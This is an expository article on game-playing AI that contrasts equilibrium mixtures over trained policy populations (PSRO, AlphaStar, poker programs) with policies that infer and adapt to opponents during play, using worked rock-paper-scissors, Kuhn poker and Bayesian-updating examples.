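# Equilibrium mixtures over a policy population versus policies that adapt to the opponent during play

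## Policy populations, equilibrium mixtures and adaptive policies

Systems trained to play competitive games often learn many ways of playing instead of one. A *policy* is a complete rule for playing a game, which maps what a player has seen so far to probabilities over actions. A *policy population* is a finite set of trained policies available to a player. One way to use a population against an opponent, taken from game theory, is to compute suitable probabilities over its policies, draw one before the game begins and play it to the end. The alternative is to play a single policy that identifies its opponent during the game and responds accordingly.

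Whether an equilibrium mixture or an adaptive policy earns more depends on the game and the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show why and to introduce most of the terms.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Two players choose at the same moment. The winner of the round gains 1, the loser pays 1, and a tie is worth 0. These are the payoffs to the player who picks the row:

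| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In every cell, one player's gain is the other's loss, so this is a *two-player zero-sum game*. A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given opponent or random mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock.

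A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibria are also the minimax solutions (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*), meaning that each player's policy maximizes that player's worst-case expected payoff. This payoff, which the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, is the *value of the game*, and it is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

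*Exploitability* is how much a worst-case opponent can win against a policy beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 per round, because scissors beats it every time. A coin flip between rock and paper has an exploitability of 1/2, because an opponent who plays paper wins half the rounds and ties the rest. The uniform mixture over all three moves has an exploitability of 0. Published figures may not be directly comparable, because *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sums exploitability over both players, while other papers average it. The figures in this section are for one player.

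Suppose the opponent always plays rock. The equilibrium strategy, which is to randomise uniformly, wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, for an average of 0. Always playing paper earns 1 per round. But paper loses 1 per round to scissors, so a player gains the extra point only by knowing or correctly guessing what the opponent will play. A player who chooses paper one time in five, and otherwise randomises uniformly among all three moves, gains an average of 0.2 per round against rock and loses an average of at most 0.2 per round against any opponent.

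### From a population to a payoff matrix

Complex games have far too many policies to list in a table, but a player can list the policies in a population. Each row and each column stands for one policy, and each cell holds the average payoff when the row policy meets the column policy over many simulated *episodes*, which are plays of the game from start to finish.

The matrix is solved as it would be if the rows were single actions. A linear programme finds the probabilities over the rows that maximise the expected payoff against the worst column. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the expected payoff is *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. Guaranteeing a payoff of *v* requires all three to be at least *v*. They add up to zero, so *v* cannot exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if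 *r*, *p* and *s* are equal.

Probabilities that solve such a matrix form an *equilibrium mixture* over the population. This mixture is a *restricted equilibrium*, meaning an equilibrium of the game in which players may use only policies in the population. The matrix does not include payoffs against any other policy. If a population holds only rock and paper, its restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. In the full game, this policy is as exploitable as any policy can be, because scissors always beats it.

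### The PSRO loop

So the population has to be a good one, and simple self-play, in which a policy trains against the latest version of itself, can fail to produce it. In the standard illustration, from DeepMind (2019), an agent that favours rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then by one that plays scissors, and then by one that plays rock again. One way to avoid this cycle is to keep the old policies as opponents.

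Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general method, Policy-Space Response Oracles or PSRO. It begins with a small population, typically one policy that acts at random, and then repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other in simulation and enter the average payoffs in the matrix.
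2. Solve the matrix for an equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a best response to that mixture. At the start of each training episode the system samples one opponent policy from the mixture, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the new policy against it. The opponents themselves do not change, so this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.
4. Add the new policy to the population, simulate only the missing matrix entries, and go back to the second step.

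The loop ends when no new policy can beat the current mixture. In practice it usually ends earlier, when the budget runs out or the estimated gain from another best response drops below a threshold. The second step can also weight the policies by other rules. Equal weight on every earlier policy gives classical fictitious play, while putting all the weight on the newest policy makes the loop cycle through rock, paper and scissors again. If every equilibrium and best response is computed exactly, the mixture reaches a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

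How it gets there is less reassuring. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, runs the loop on rock-paper-scissors with a separate population for each player. The table gives his populations and player 1's mixtures, with player 1's exploitability worked out alongside:

| Generation | Player 1 has | Player 2 has | Player 1's equilibrium mixture | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
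| 1 | rock | paper | rock | 1 |
| 2 | rock, scissors | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, scissors | rock, paper | 2/3 rock, 1/3 scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | all three | rock, paper | 2/3 paper, 1/3 scissors | 2/3 |
| 5 | all three | all three | 1/3 each | 0 |

Between generations 3 and 4, player 1 gains a policy and becomes easier to beat. The new mixture is right only against an opponent who has no scissors. In *Self-Play PSRO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress the general problem that a restricted equilibrium can be arbitrarily exploitable before the loop finishes, and that in large games the loop does not finish.

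The restricted equilibrium may not be the safest mixture the population allows. In the population of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses 1 per round to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest loses at most 1/3 per round on average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use the term population exploitability for the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of the population can achieve. Their method trains several candidate policies and adds the one that reduces this figure the most.

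They also proved that for any rule that picks the training target from the population's own payoffs alone, there are games in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In such a game with 100 strategies, adding them all takes 99 rounds of training, even if the equilibrium uses only three strategies and a rule with knowledge of the full game could finish in five rounds. That better-informed rule isn't available in a large game, so the result is more useful as a warning about the ordinary method than as a way to improve it. A population from a real training run should be considered incomplete unless someone has shown otherwise.

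### Drawing one policy and keeping it

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) defines playing the mixture as sampling one policy at the start of each episode, with the equilibrium probabilities, and executing that policy for the whole episode.

Now suppose an episode lasts ten rounds and the population contains three policies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. The payoff matrix is the table at the top of this section multiplied by ten, and the equilibrium mixture again gives each policy a probability of one third. A player who draws "always rock" plays rock in all ten rounds, even after losing the first nine. The player's average score over the draws is 0 against any opponent from the same population.

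An opponent from outside the population, which we call the watcher, picks at random in the first round and then plays whatever beats the move it has just seen. Its expected payoff is 0 in the first round, and it wins the other nine. No opponent can do better, because none can expect to profit from the first round, so the mixture has an exploitability of exactly 9 over the episode. A player who randomises afresh in every round has an exploitability of 0. The mixture does worse because the population of three is too limited, not because the player draws a policy once and keeps it. There are 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, and a player who draws one of them with equal probability and sticks to it is indistinguishable from one who randomises every round.

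The best-known use of the idea is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how a league of agents trained against one another for 14 days, after which the team sampled agents for its matches from the league's Nash distribution. The team sampled without replacement, which departs slightly from a true equilibrium mixture, where the same policy can be drawn twice in a row. AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each, and MaNa said he faced different strategies in almost every game.

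Each of those agents reacted to what it saw on the map. A player that keeps one policy for the episode follows a fixed rule, but that rule may well include responses to the opponent's moves. The player does give up the chance to switch to another member of the population if the policy it drew turns out to be a poor match for the opponent.

### One policy that adapts

An *adaptive policy* is one whose later actions depend on what the opponent's earlier behaviour reveals about that opponent. The watcher is a crude example. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always plays rock, it earns 9, while the mixture of three earns 0 on average. Always playing paper would have earned 10. The shortfall is usually measured as *regret*, the difference between what the best fixed alternative would have earned against the same opponent actions and what the player earned. The watcher's regret here is 1,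 because it uses one round to find out what the opponent plays, and the mixture's is 10 on average.

An opponent who knows the watcher's rule can win every round after the first by cycling from rock to scissors to paper, so the watcher's exploitability is 9, no better than the mixture's.

More refined adaptive policies use beliefs about the opponent. A *prior* gives each possible opponent policy a probability before play, and the *posterior* is those probabilities updated on what the player has observed. With a prior of 1/3 on each of the three constant policies, seeing rock once raises the probability of "always rock" to 1. Liu and colleagues train a single neural network that takes in the history of observations and a prior, and it implicitly learns to do this updating, which is in effect Bayesian inference. Albrecht and colleagues describe a related design in which one network compresses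 a player's observations into a short summary of how the others behave, and the policy takes that summary as an extra input.

In most games, players learn about their opponents more gradually. Liu and colleagues use a game called running-with-scissors, in which two players roam a grid collecting rock, paper and scissors items, then compare inventories when they meet, after at most 500 time steps. Each player sees only a four-by-four patch in front of it. An adaptive player can observe what its opponent is gathering before it fills its own inventory, whereas a player that has drawn a rock-gathering policy from an equilibrium mixture gathers rock whatever its opponent does.

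The two approaches overlap in training. The watcher is a best response to the uniform mixture of the three constant policies, so another PSRO iteration could add it to the population, where it would be favoured over all three in the payoff matrix. The approaches differ during play, when an equilibrium mixture relies on a policy drawn in advance and an adaptive policy relies on what it infers about the opponent as the game proceeds.

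There are three positions on that choice. The first is that a player should play the equilibrium mixture, because it limits the loss against every opponent it covers and the player does not need to know which one is present. The second is that a player should infer who the opponent is and respond, because few real opponents play an equilibrium and in many games the player can identify them early enough to respond. The third is that a player should exploit the opponent only as far as a fixed limit on losses allows, like the player who chooses paper outright one time in five.

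They part on five questions:

1. How much can a player learn about the opponent before it must commit? In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, nothing.
2. How long does it face the same opponent? One exploratory round is cheap when there are nine to follow.
3. How far do opponents stray from equilibrium, and from the policies in the population?
4. Do they adapt in return, as the opponent who fools the watcher does?
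5. Is the game two-player and zero-sum? With a third player, or with interests in common, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its owner the equilibrium payoff.

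## The case for playing the equilibrium mixture

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium mixture can expect at least the value of the game, even if the opponent knows the probabilities in advance. This guarantee, which no policy outside equilibrium offers, is most of the case for playing the mixture. The other evidence is a series of programs that beat professionals without trying to model their opponents.

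### The minimax guarantee

When player 1 plays policy *x* and player 2 plays policy *y*, player 1's expected payoff is *u*(*x*, *y*) and player 2's is −*u*(*x*, *y*). Suppose that policies *a* and *b* form a Nash equilibrium in which player 1's expected payoff is *v*.

- Player 2 cannot gain by leaving *b*. Since player 1 loses only what player 2 gains, *u*(*a*, *y*) ≥ *v* for every policy *y*.
- Player 1 cannot gain by leaving *a*, so *u*(*x*, *b*) ≤ *v* for every policy *x*.

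The inequality *u*(*a*, *y*) ≥ *v* is the minimax guarantee. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than *v*, because player 2 can always play *b*, so *v* is the value of the game. If the rules favour one seat, the value is negative for the other seat, and players can cancel the difference by swapping seats between games.

The derivation holds for any *y*, so player 2 may change policy between episodes, react to all of player 1's past play, or know *a* exactly. Player 1 needs no records of past games, no model of the opponent and no assumption that the opponent will stay the same, but it must make a fresh draw for each episode and keep the result secret.

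Deception fails for the same reason. An opponent deceives by creating a false belief that changes how its victim plays later. It might throw three games to look like a beginner, wait for the victim to start playing loosely, and then win back more than it lost. A player whose probabilities never change won't start playing loosely, so the opponent gains nothing from losing those games.

Player 1 doesn't need to know which equilibrium player 2 is playing. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, point out that this fails with three or more players, which is one reason the guarantee does not extend to those games.

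### Which mistakes cost the opponent

The equilibrium player earns more than *v* on average only when the opponent sometimes plays a move that is not a best response to the equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, every move is a best response to the uniform mixture, so a player using that mixture breaks even on average however the opponent plays.

Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, is small enough to check by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can bet, and the first player then calls or folds. If both players check, the higher card wins. In one equilibrium, the first player always bets a king, bets a jack one time in three as a bluff, and never bets a queen. When both players use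 equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

If the second player calls bets with a jack, each call loses an extra chip because a jack can't beat anything, and the equilibrium player's average rises from −1/18 to +1/9 without any adjustment. Folding every queen to a bet is also a mistake, since a first player who knew about it could bluff with every jack and average +1/18. But the equilibrium player still averages −1/18. It bluffs just often enough that the second player loses the same amount on average by calling with a queen as by folding it, so it gains nothing extra from an opponent who always does one or the other.

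The choice of equilibrium matters here too. In another equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player checks every hand, then decides whether to call if the opponent bets. This equilibrium has the same guarantee, but an opponent who would call a bet with a jack never faces one, and so loses nothing by this mistake.

Players can make far more kinds of mistakes in full-sized poker. A player dealt a seven and a two of different suits as a starting hand should usually fold, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) note that any other action loses more on average. In a game this complicated, even tying an equilibrium player is hard, so an equilibrium program should win on average against people without any information about them.

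### The record from 2017 to 2022

Libratus, the program in that 2017 paper, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a result to which The Gradient's *Libratus* attaches a statistical significance of 99.98%. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

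The game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, so Libratus first solved a simplified version that merges similar hands and similar bet sizes. Once play reached the third of four betting rounds, it solved the rest of the game in finer detail. Earlier programs that did this assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy until then, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead solved a modified game in which the opponent, whatever cards it held, could decline to play on and take the payoff the original strategy would have allowed. Brown and Sandholm proved that if its estimates of those payoffs are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available for that part of the game.

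Libratus used its four human opponents' bets to help choose which missing branches of its strategy to fill in, but it filled them with equilibrium play rather than replies tailored to those players.

Pluribus followed in July 2019 and beat professionals at six-player hold'em with a strategy that took no account of their habits. In one format, a professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost 0.032 big blinds per hand, according to Discover Magazine's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. Brown told the magazine that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to watch it and adapt. The minimax guarantee doesn't hold with six players, so this is evidence that a fixed strategy can be hard to exploit in practice, but little evidence about the theorem.

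In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts without search or explicit opponent modelling. The training method modifies the rewards using a fixed reference policy, lets learning settle on a stable policy in the modified game, then repeats with that policy as the new reference. In the experiments, this process approached an equilibrium.

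AlphaStar is the only program in this group that drew its policies from an equilibrium mixture over a trained population. Its two 5–0 wins, played in December 2018 and made public the following month, show that such a mixture can beat professionals. They are weaker evidence that the mixture is safe, because five games gave each professional little chance to find a style that the league had missed.

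Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that every program that had by then become superhuman at checkers, chess, Go or two-player poker came from an attempt to approximate an equilibrium rather than detect opponents' weaknesses. They added that the known methods of exploitation needed too many games to compete with human ability outside small games. This was a good argument for building equilibrium programs in 2019, but no adaptive program played the same people, so nobody knows whether one would have won more against them.

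### Newer systems

Since 2025, researchers have applied fixed, near-equilibrium play to games with far more hidden information than poker. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Before each move, Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions consistent with its observations, builds a game tree from them, and computes an approximate equilibrium. It won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked human 16–4. That match took two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten games.

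Obscuro chooses among at most three of its most likely moves rather than playing its computed probabilities exactly. It scored 70.2% against a version of itself without this limit, so reducing randomness evidently helps against an opponent that isn't looking for patterns. The experiment can't show how much it would hurt against an opponent that tries to exploit them.

A longer test of that kind took place in Stratego, where DeepNash had fallen short of the best humans. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) had their program Ataraxos play 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Ataraxos learns by playing itself, under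 a penalty that keeps its choices varied and weakens as training goes on. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

These results favour equilibrium-like play but not policy populations, since neither Obscuro nor Ataraxos draws from one. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested whether a pool of opponents is needed. They trained a single network for Generals.io, a two-player war game with hidden territory, only against its current self, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Simple self-play can cycle between strategies, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, but any cycling in this game evidently wasn't bad enough to prevent these wins. Win rates against people don't measure how much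 the network could lose to an opponent that set out to exploit its weaknesses.

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) plays the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, in which both sides choose their moves simultaneously, and it computes an approximate equilibrium at every decision. Yu tested the benefit of this by replacing the equilibrium solver with a common search method that computes no equilibrium, keeping the same neural network and giving the replacement ten times as many iterations. The replacement won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the original, so the two looked equally good. Yu then tested each version against an opponent that could see its probabilities and the hidden information, and chose its replies accordingly. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the replacement and 49.6% against the equilibrium version.

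A tournament between programs that don't adapt would not have shown this difference. The informed opponent searched for good local replies rather than the best policy over the whole game, so a worst-case opponent might still do better than 49.6%. Against people, PokaiTrainer is good but well short of superhuman, winning 59% of 150 best-of-three sets on a public ladder. Strong players beat an earlier Pokémon program by adapting to it over a few games, but PokaiTrainer's win rate did not fall as a set went on.

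### Safe against the population, or against everyone

The proof of the guarantee lets *y* range over every policy in the game. In a restricted game, *y* ranges only over the population, so the guarantee covers only opponents drawn from it. For example, the equilibrium mixture for a population of rock and paper is pure paper, which is safe against both but loses to scissors.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) splits exploitability into two parts: what an opponent can win with policies already in the population, and the discovery gap, which is how much more it can win with policies from outside. For pure paper, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Solving the payoff matrix more precisely reduces only the first part, so even a perfectly solved matrix can produce a mixture that loses every game to a policy from outside the population.

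A system can choose its mixture to guard against opponents outside the population. In McAleer and colleagues' Anytime PSRO, one player is limited to the population while its opponent trains without that limit, and the algorithm searches for the mixture that loses least to that opponent. When the population contains only rock and paper, this is the safer mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Apart from training error, the mixture's exploitability never rises from one iteration to the next.

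Ordinary PSRO closes the gap completely if the game is finite and each iteration solves the matrix exactly and finds exact best responses. If some policy in the game beats the current mixture, the loop adds one that does. If none does for either player, the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop must stop. Bighashdel and colleagues state a weaker condition for trained responses: whenever a profitable deviation exists, training must have some chance of finding one, and the loop must run for enough iterations. The number required may be far too large to run in practice. They cite a proof that double oracle, the exact method on which PSRO builds, can take exponentially many iterations in games that unfold over several moves.

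The final check is much weaker when the best responses are approximate. In a game that favours neither seat, if every trained response earns within ε of the true best response, and the trained response wins nothing from the mixture, then no policy can win more than ε from it. Deep reinforcement learning guarantees no such ε, so a search that fails to beat the mixture gives only a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability. In their survey, Bighashdel and colleagues call a mixture that nobody could beat with the available computing power a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium.

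The errors can also be systematic. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) save simulation by training new policies on recorded games between members of the population. They warn that these records may not cover the situations that a true best response would create. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if no policy in the population plays scissors, the records contain no examples of the move the system needs to discover. They reduce the problem by adding deliberate exploration when collecting the games.

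Wang and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect training in small games where they could measure exploitability exactly. Their method gives each new policy the weight it would have earned if it had been available from the start. With exact best responses in Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, this produced less exploitable play than giving all policies equal weight at each expansion. When they replaced a tenth of the actions in each best response with random ones, equal weighting produced the less exploitable play. They attribute this reversal to their method putting too much weight on early, noisy responses.

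If an exact search finds no profitable deviation from a restricted equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Researchers can run this search in Leduc poker but not in StarCraft II, so a StarCraft II player who relies on a league's equilibrium mixture is assuming that the league contains, or can already handle, whatever the next opponent will do. That assumption can fail badly even in simple games. The mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors was an exact equilibrium of the matrix for those three policies, but it still lost nine rounds in ten to the watcher.

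### One game and many

Even the full guarantee applies only to average results. Zhang and Sandholm note that an exact equilibrium player should occasionally lose to an opponent who moves at random, although Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against such an opponent. Strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, so good players beat the best players more often than in chess. Sokota and colleagues scheduled 20 games partly for that reason.

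Drawing one policy and keeping it makes the total score vary more than randomising afresh each round. Against an opponent who plays rock for ten rounds, the mixture of three constant policies scores 10, 0 or −10 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.2. A player who randomises each round also averages 0, but with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

Luck averages out over many episodes, even if the opponent adapts between them. If each episode's payoff is between −1 and 1, the probability that the average over *n* episodes falls at least *t* below the value of the game is at most exp(−*nt*²/2), by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. For a shortfall of 0.1, this bound is 61% after 100 episodes and less than 1% after 1,000.

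The guarantee is weaker for a player who plays only one game. If the game is fair and cannot end in a draw, equilibrium play gives the player at least an even chance of winning against any opponent, from a beginner to a world champion, though a player might reasonably hope for better odds against a beginner.

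## The case for inferring the opponent during play

The minimax guarantee holds against any opponent, but a player often knows something about the one it faces. It may have a population of plausible opponents and a rough idea of how likely each one is, which together give it a prior. Under that prior, the policy with the highest expected payoff over the whole episode is one that updates its beliefs as it observes the opponent and acts on them. Averaged over the prior, it does at least as well as any policy fixed at the start or any mixture of such policies, including the equilibrium mixture. This result doesn't cover opponents outside the prior.

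### Why updating pays on average

Suppose the opponent uses policy *k* with prior probability *w*(*k*). The player observes evidence *h*, such as the opponent's first move, and then chooses an action *a* that earns *u*(*a*, *k*) on average against policy *k*. Let P(*h*) be the overall probability of the evidence and P(*k* | *h*) the posterior probability of policy *k*.

- If the player fixes *a* in advance, it expects Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*(*k*) *u*(*a*, *k*). The posteriors, weighted by how often each one occurs, average out to the prior, so this equals Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*k* | *h*) *u*(*a*, *k*).
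- If the player chooses *a* after seeing *h*, it expects Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h*) max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*k* | *h*) *u*(*a*, *k*).

For every *h*, the best action earns at least as much as the action fixed in advance, so the second total is at least as large as the first. The totals are equal if a single action is best whatever the evidence. Drawing the action at random doesn't help, because a mixture earns the average of what its actions earn, which can't exceed what the best of them earns.

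When an episode has several decisions, the player works backwards from the last one, which the argument above covers. Once the player knows how it will act there, it can treat the previous decision as the last, with payoffs that include what follows, and so on back to the start. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) used the same inequality to prove that a backward calculation of this kind finds the best response to a poker opponent whose policy is uncertain. The calculation considers every possible policy, including those that react to the opponent in some fixed way, as AlphaStar's agents did, so no policy can beat the result on average.

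The gain from updating depends on the prior over opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the gain is large if the opponent is equally likely to always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors, because an adaptive policy beats such an opponent in nine rounds out of ten. It is zero if the opponent randomises uniformly in every round.

### Calculating the posterior

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

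P(*k* | *h*) = *w*(*k*) P(*h* | *k*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*(*j*) P(*h* | *j*)

Here P(*h* | *k*) is the probability of the evidence if the opponent is using policy *k*. Suppose policy A opens with rock 80% of the time and policy B 20% of the time, and the player considers them equally likely. If the opponent opens with rock, the probability of A becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. If the same opponent opens a second game with rock, and the two choices are independent, the probability becomes (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.94.

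Each rock is four times as likely under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds on A by four. Two rocks therefore raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1. A player who started with a 10% belief in A, or odds of 1:9, would reach 16:9 after two rocks, a probability of 0.64.

If each policy picks one move at the start of a match and repeats it throughout, the second rock is certain to follow the first, so the posterior stays at 0.80. A player who treats the second rock as independent evidence becomes too confident.

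Now suppose A and B choose independently in every round, and play scissors whenever they don't play rock. If the opponent is equally likely to be A or B, it is as likely to play rock as scissors. The best first move is rock, which ties with rock, beats scissors and earns 0.5 on average. A player that must fix its moves in advance can do no better than to play rock in every round.

A player who updates does slightly better in the second round. After seeing rock, it expects another rock with probability 0.68, so it switches to paper, which earns 0.36. After seeing scissors, it stays with rock, which earns 0.68. Its average payoff is 0.52 in the second round and 0.60 in the third, and over a long match it approaches 0.70, the average for a player who knows from the start whether it faces A or B. The equilibrium player averages 0 in every round.

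When the opponent's choices are hidden, P(*h* | *k*) has to sum over every hidden choice that fits the evidence. Liu and colleagues use a small version of the card game goofspiel, in which five point cards, worth 5 down to 1, come up in order. The players start with identical hands of five cards and bid for each point card by secretly playing one card from their hand. The higher bid takes the points. The players learn who won each point card but not what the other player bid. Liu and colleagues compute the exact posterior by adding up the probabilities of all the bidding orders (at most 120) that fit the results so far.

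Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a matcher, who always bids the value of the point card, or a random bidder. The first card is worth 5, and the player bids 3 and loses. The player was certain to lose to the matcher, who would have bid 5, but had only a 2/5 probability of losing to the random bidder. The probability that the opponent is the matcher therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71.

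A different bid would have given the player different information. If it bids 1 and loses, the probability of the matcher rises only to 0.56, because a random bidder usually beats a 1 as well. If it bids 5, a tie raises the probability to 0.83 and a win rules the matcher out, but the player has used up its best card. The backward calculation accounts for both the information gained and the card used, so the player may choose a move that earns less now because it reveals more about the opponent.

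### Responding while still unsure

The player still has to turn a posterior into a move. Imagine that one round remains and the posterior is 45% always rock, 15% always paper and 40% always scissors. Southey and colleagues compare three ways of responding, which in this case give:

| Response | Move | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the whole posterior | rock | 0.25 |
| Best response to the most likely opponent | paper | 0.05 |
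| Thompson sampling: draw an opponent from the posterior and play the best response to it | varies | 0.08 |

Paper beats the most likely opponent but loses to always scissors, which is almost as likely. Rock's expected payoff is five times paper's, even though rock isn't the best response to the most likely opponent.

A player can find the best response to the whole posterior by finding the best response to the average opponent. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, restates a theorem that a policy's expected payoff against a set of possible opponents equals its payoff against their average. In the example, the player can treat the opponent as one who plays rock 45% of the time, paper 15% and scissors 40%. In longer games, the player has to average complete plans for the game, because averaging the probabilities separately at each decision usually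 gives the wrong payoff.

The choice of response matters less once the posterior concentrates on one strategy. Southey and colleagues tested all three responses in Leduc poker, in 200-hand matches with 1,000 possible opponent strategies sampled from the prior. The three performed about equally well, because one strategy dominated the posterior within 20 hands.

Ganzfried tested three ways of responding to an opponent model in Kuhn poker, playing 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. Before each hand, the program updated its model and computed a best response for that hand alone. It always played first, a position with an equilibrium value of −1/18 of a chip per hand. Responding to the whole posterior over opponent strategies averaged 0.557 chips per hand, Thompson sampling 0.547, and responding to the most likely strategy 0.537. A player who knew each opponent's strategy from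 the start would have averaged 0.576. The best equilibrium strategy against each opponent averaged only 0.173.

Inference therefore earned more than three times as much as equilibrium play, but in what Southey and colleagues call the best possible case for a Bayesian player. The opponents drew their strategies at random from the same prior that the program used, and never changed them.

Both experiments replaced the full prior with a limited number of sampled strategies, and Ganzfried shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the player considers only three strategies, with probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their average is exactly the opponent's strategy, but as evidence accumulates, the posterior converges on the first, which fits the data slightly better than the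 others. The player then plays scissors in every round, expecting to earn 0.2 per round. It earns 0 on average, and an opponent who noticed could beat it every time with rock.

A player can also fail to collect the evidence it needs. Southey and colleagues tested an older program that built its model from observed frequencies without a prior. The model could come to predict that the opponent always had the winning hand, and the program then folded so often that it rarely saw the cards that would have corrected the model. Ganzfried makes the general point that always playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee enough information to improve it. The best policy for the whole episode avoids this needless folding because it counts the information gained from a call as part of the call's value.

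### How a network learns to update

An exact calculation requires knowing how likely each opponent is to take each action in every situation, and searching through everything that could happen. Neither is feasible in a game like StarCraft II. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a neural network with memory can learn to approximate the result without being given Bayes' rule or a model of any opponent.

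At the start of each training episode, the system clears the network's memory and draws an opponent from the prior, without giving the network the opponent's identity. After many episodes, it adjusts the network's weights to raise the average payoff. PSRO already does this when it trains a best response to a mixture, so if the new policy has a memory, training rewards it for adapting to the opponent.

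If a network trains for 1,000 episodes, 500 against each of policies A and B from the earlier example, A opens with rock in about 400 of its episodes and B in about 100. After a rock opening, the network has the same information in all 500 of these episodes, so it has to respond in the same way in each. Training favours the response with the highest average payoff over the 500, of which 80% are against A. This is the best response to the exact posterior, because the episodes that share a history contain each opponent in its posterior proportion. The network learns it without calculating the posterior by Bayes' rule.

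The network must also store whatever distinguishes one opponent from another. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. When plotted, the trained network's memory states formed a grid very similar to the grid of possible counts, and heads followed by tails led to nearly the same state as tails followed by heads.

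*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks for which the ideal behaviour could be calculated. In the gambling tasks, the network repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs, so it had to decide when to stop exploring. After training, its behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal in all 14 tasks. These tasks lasted only 20 steps and had no opponent. Mikulik and colleagues warn that the result requires a network that can represent the best policy and training that finds it, and that either condition can fail in more complex problems.

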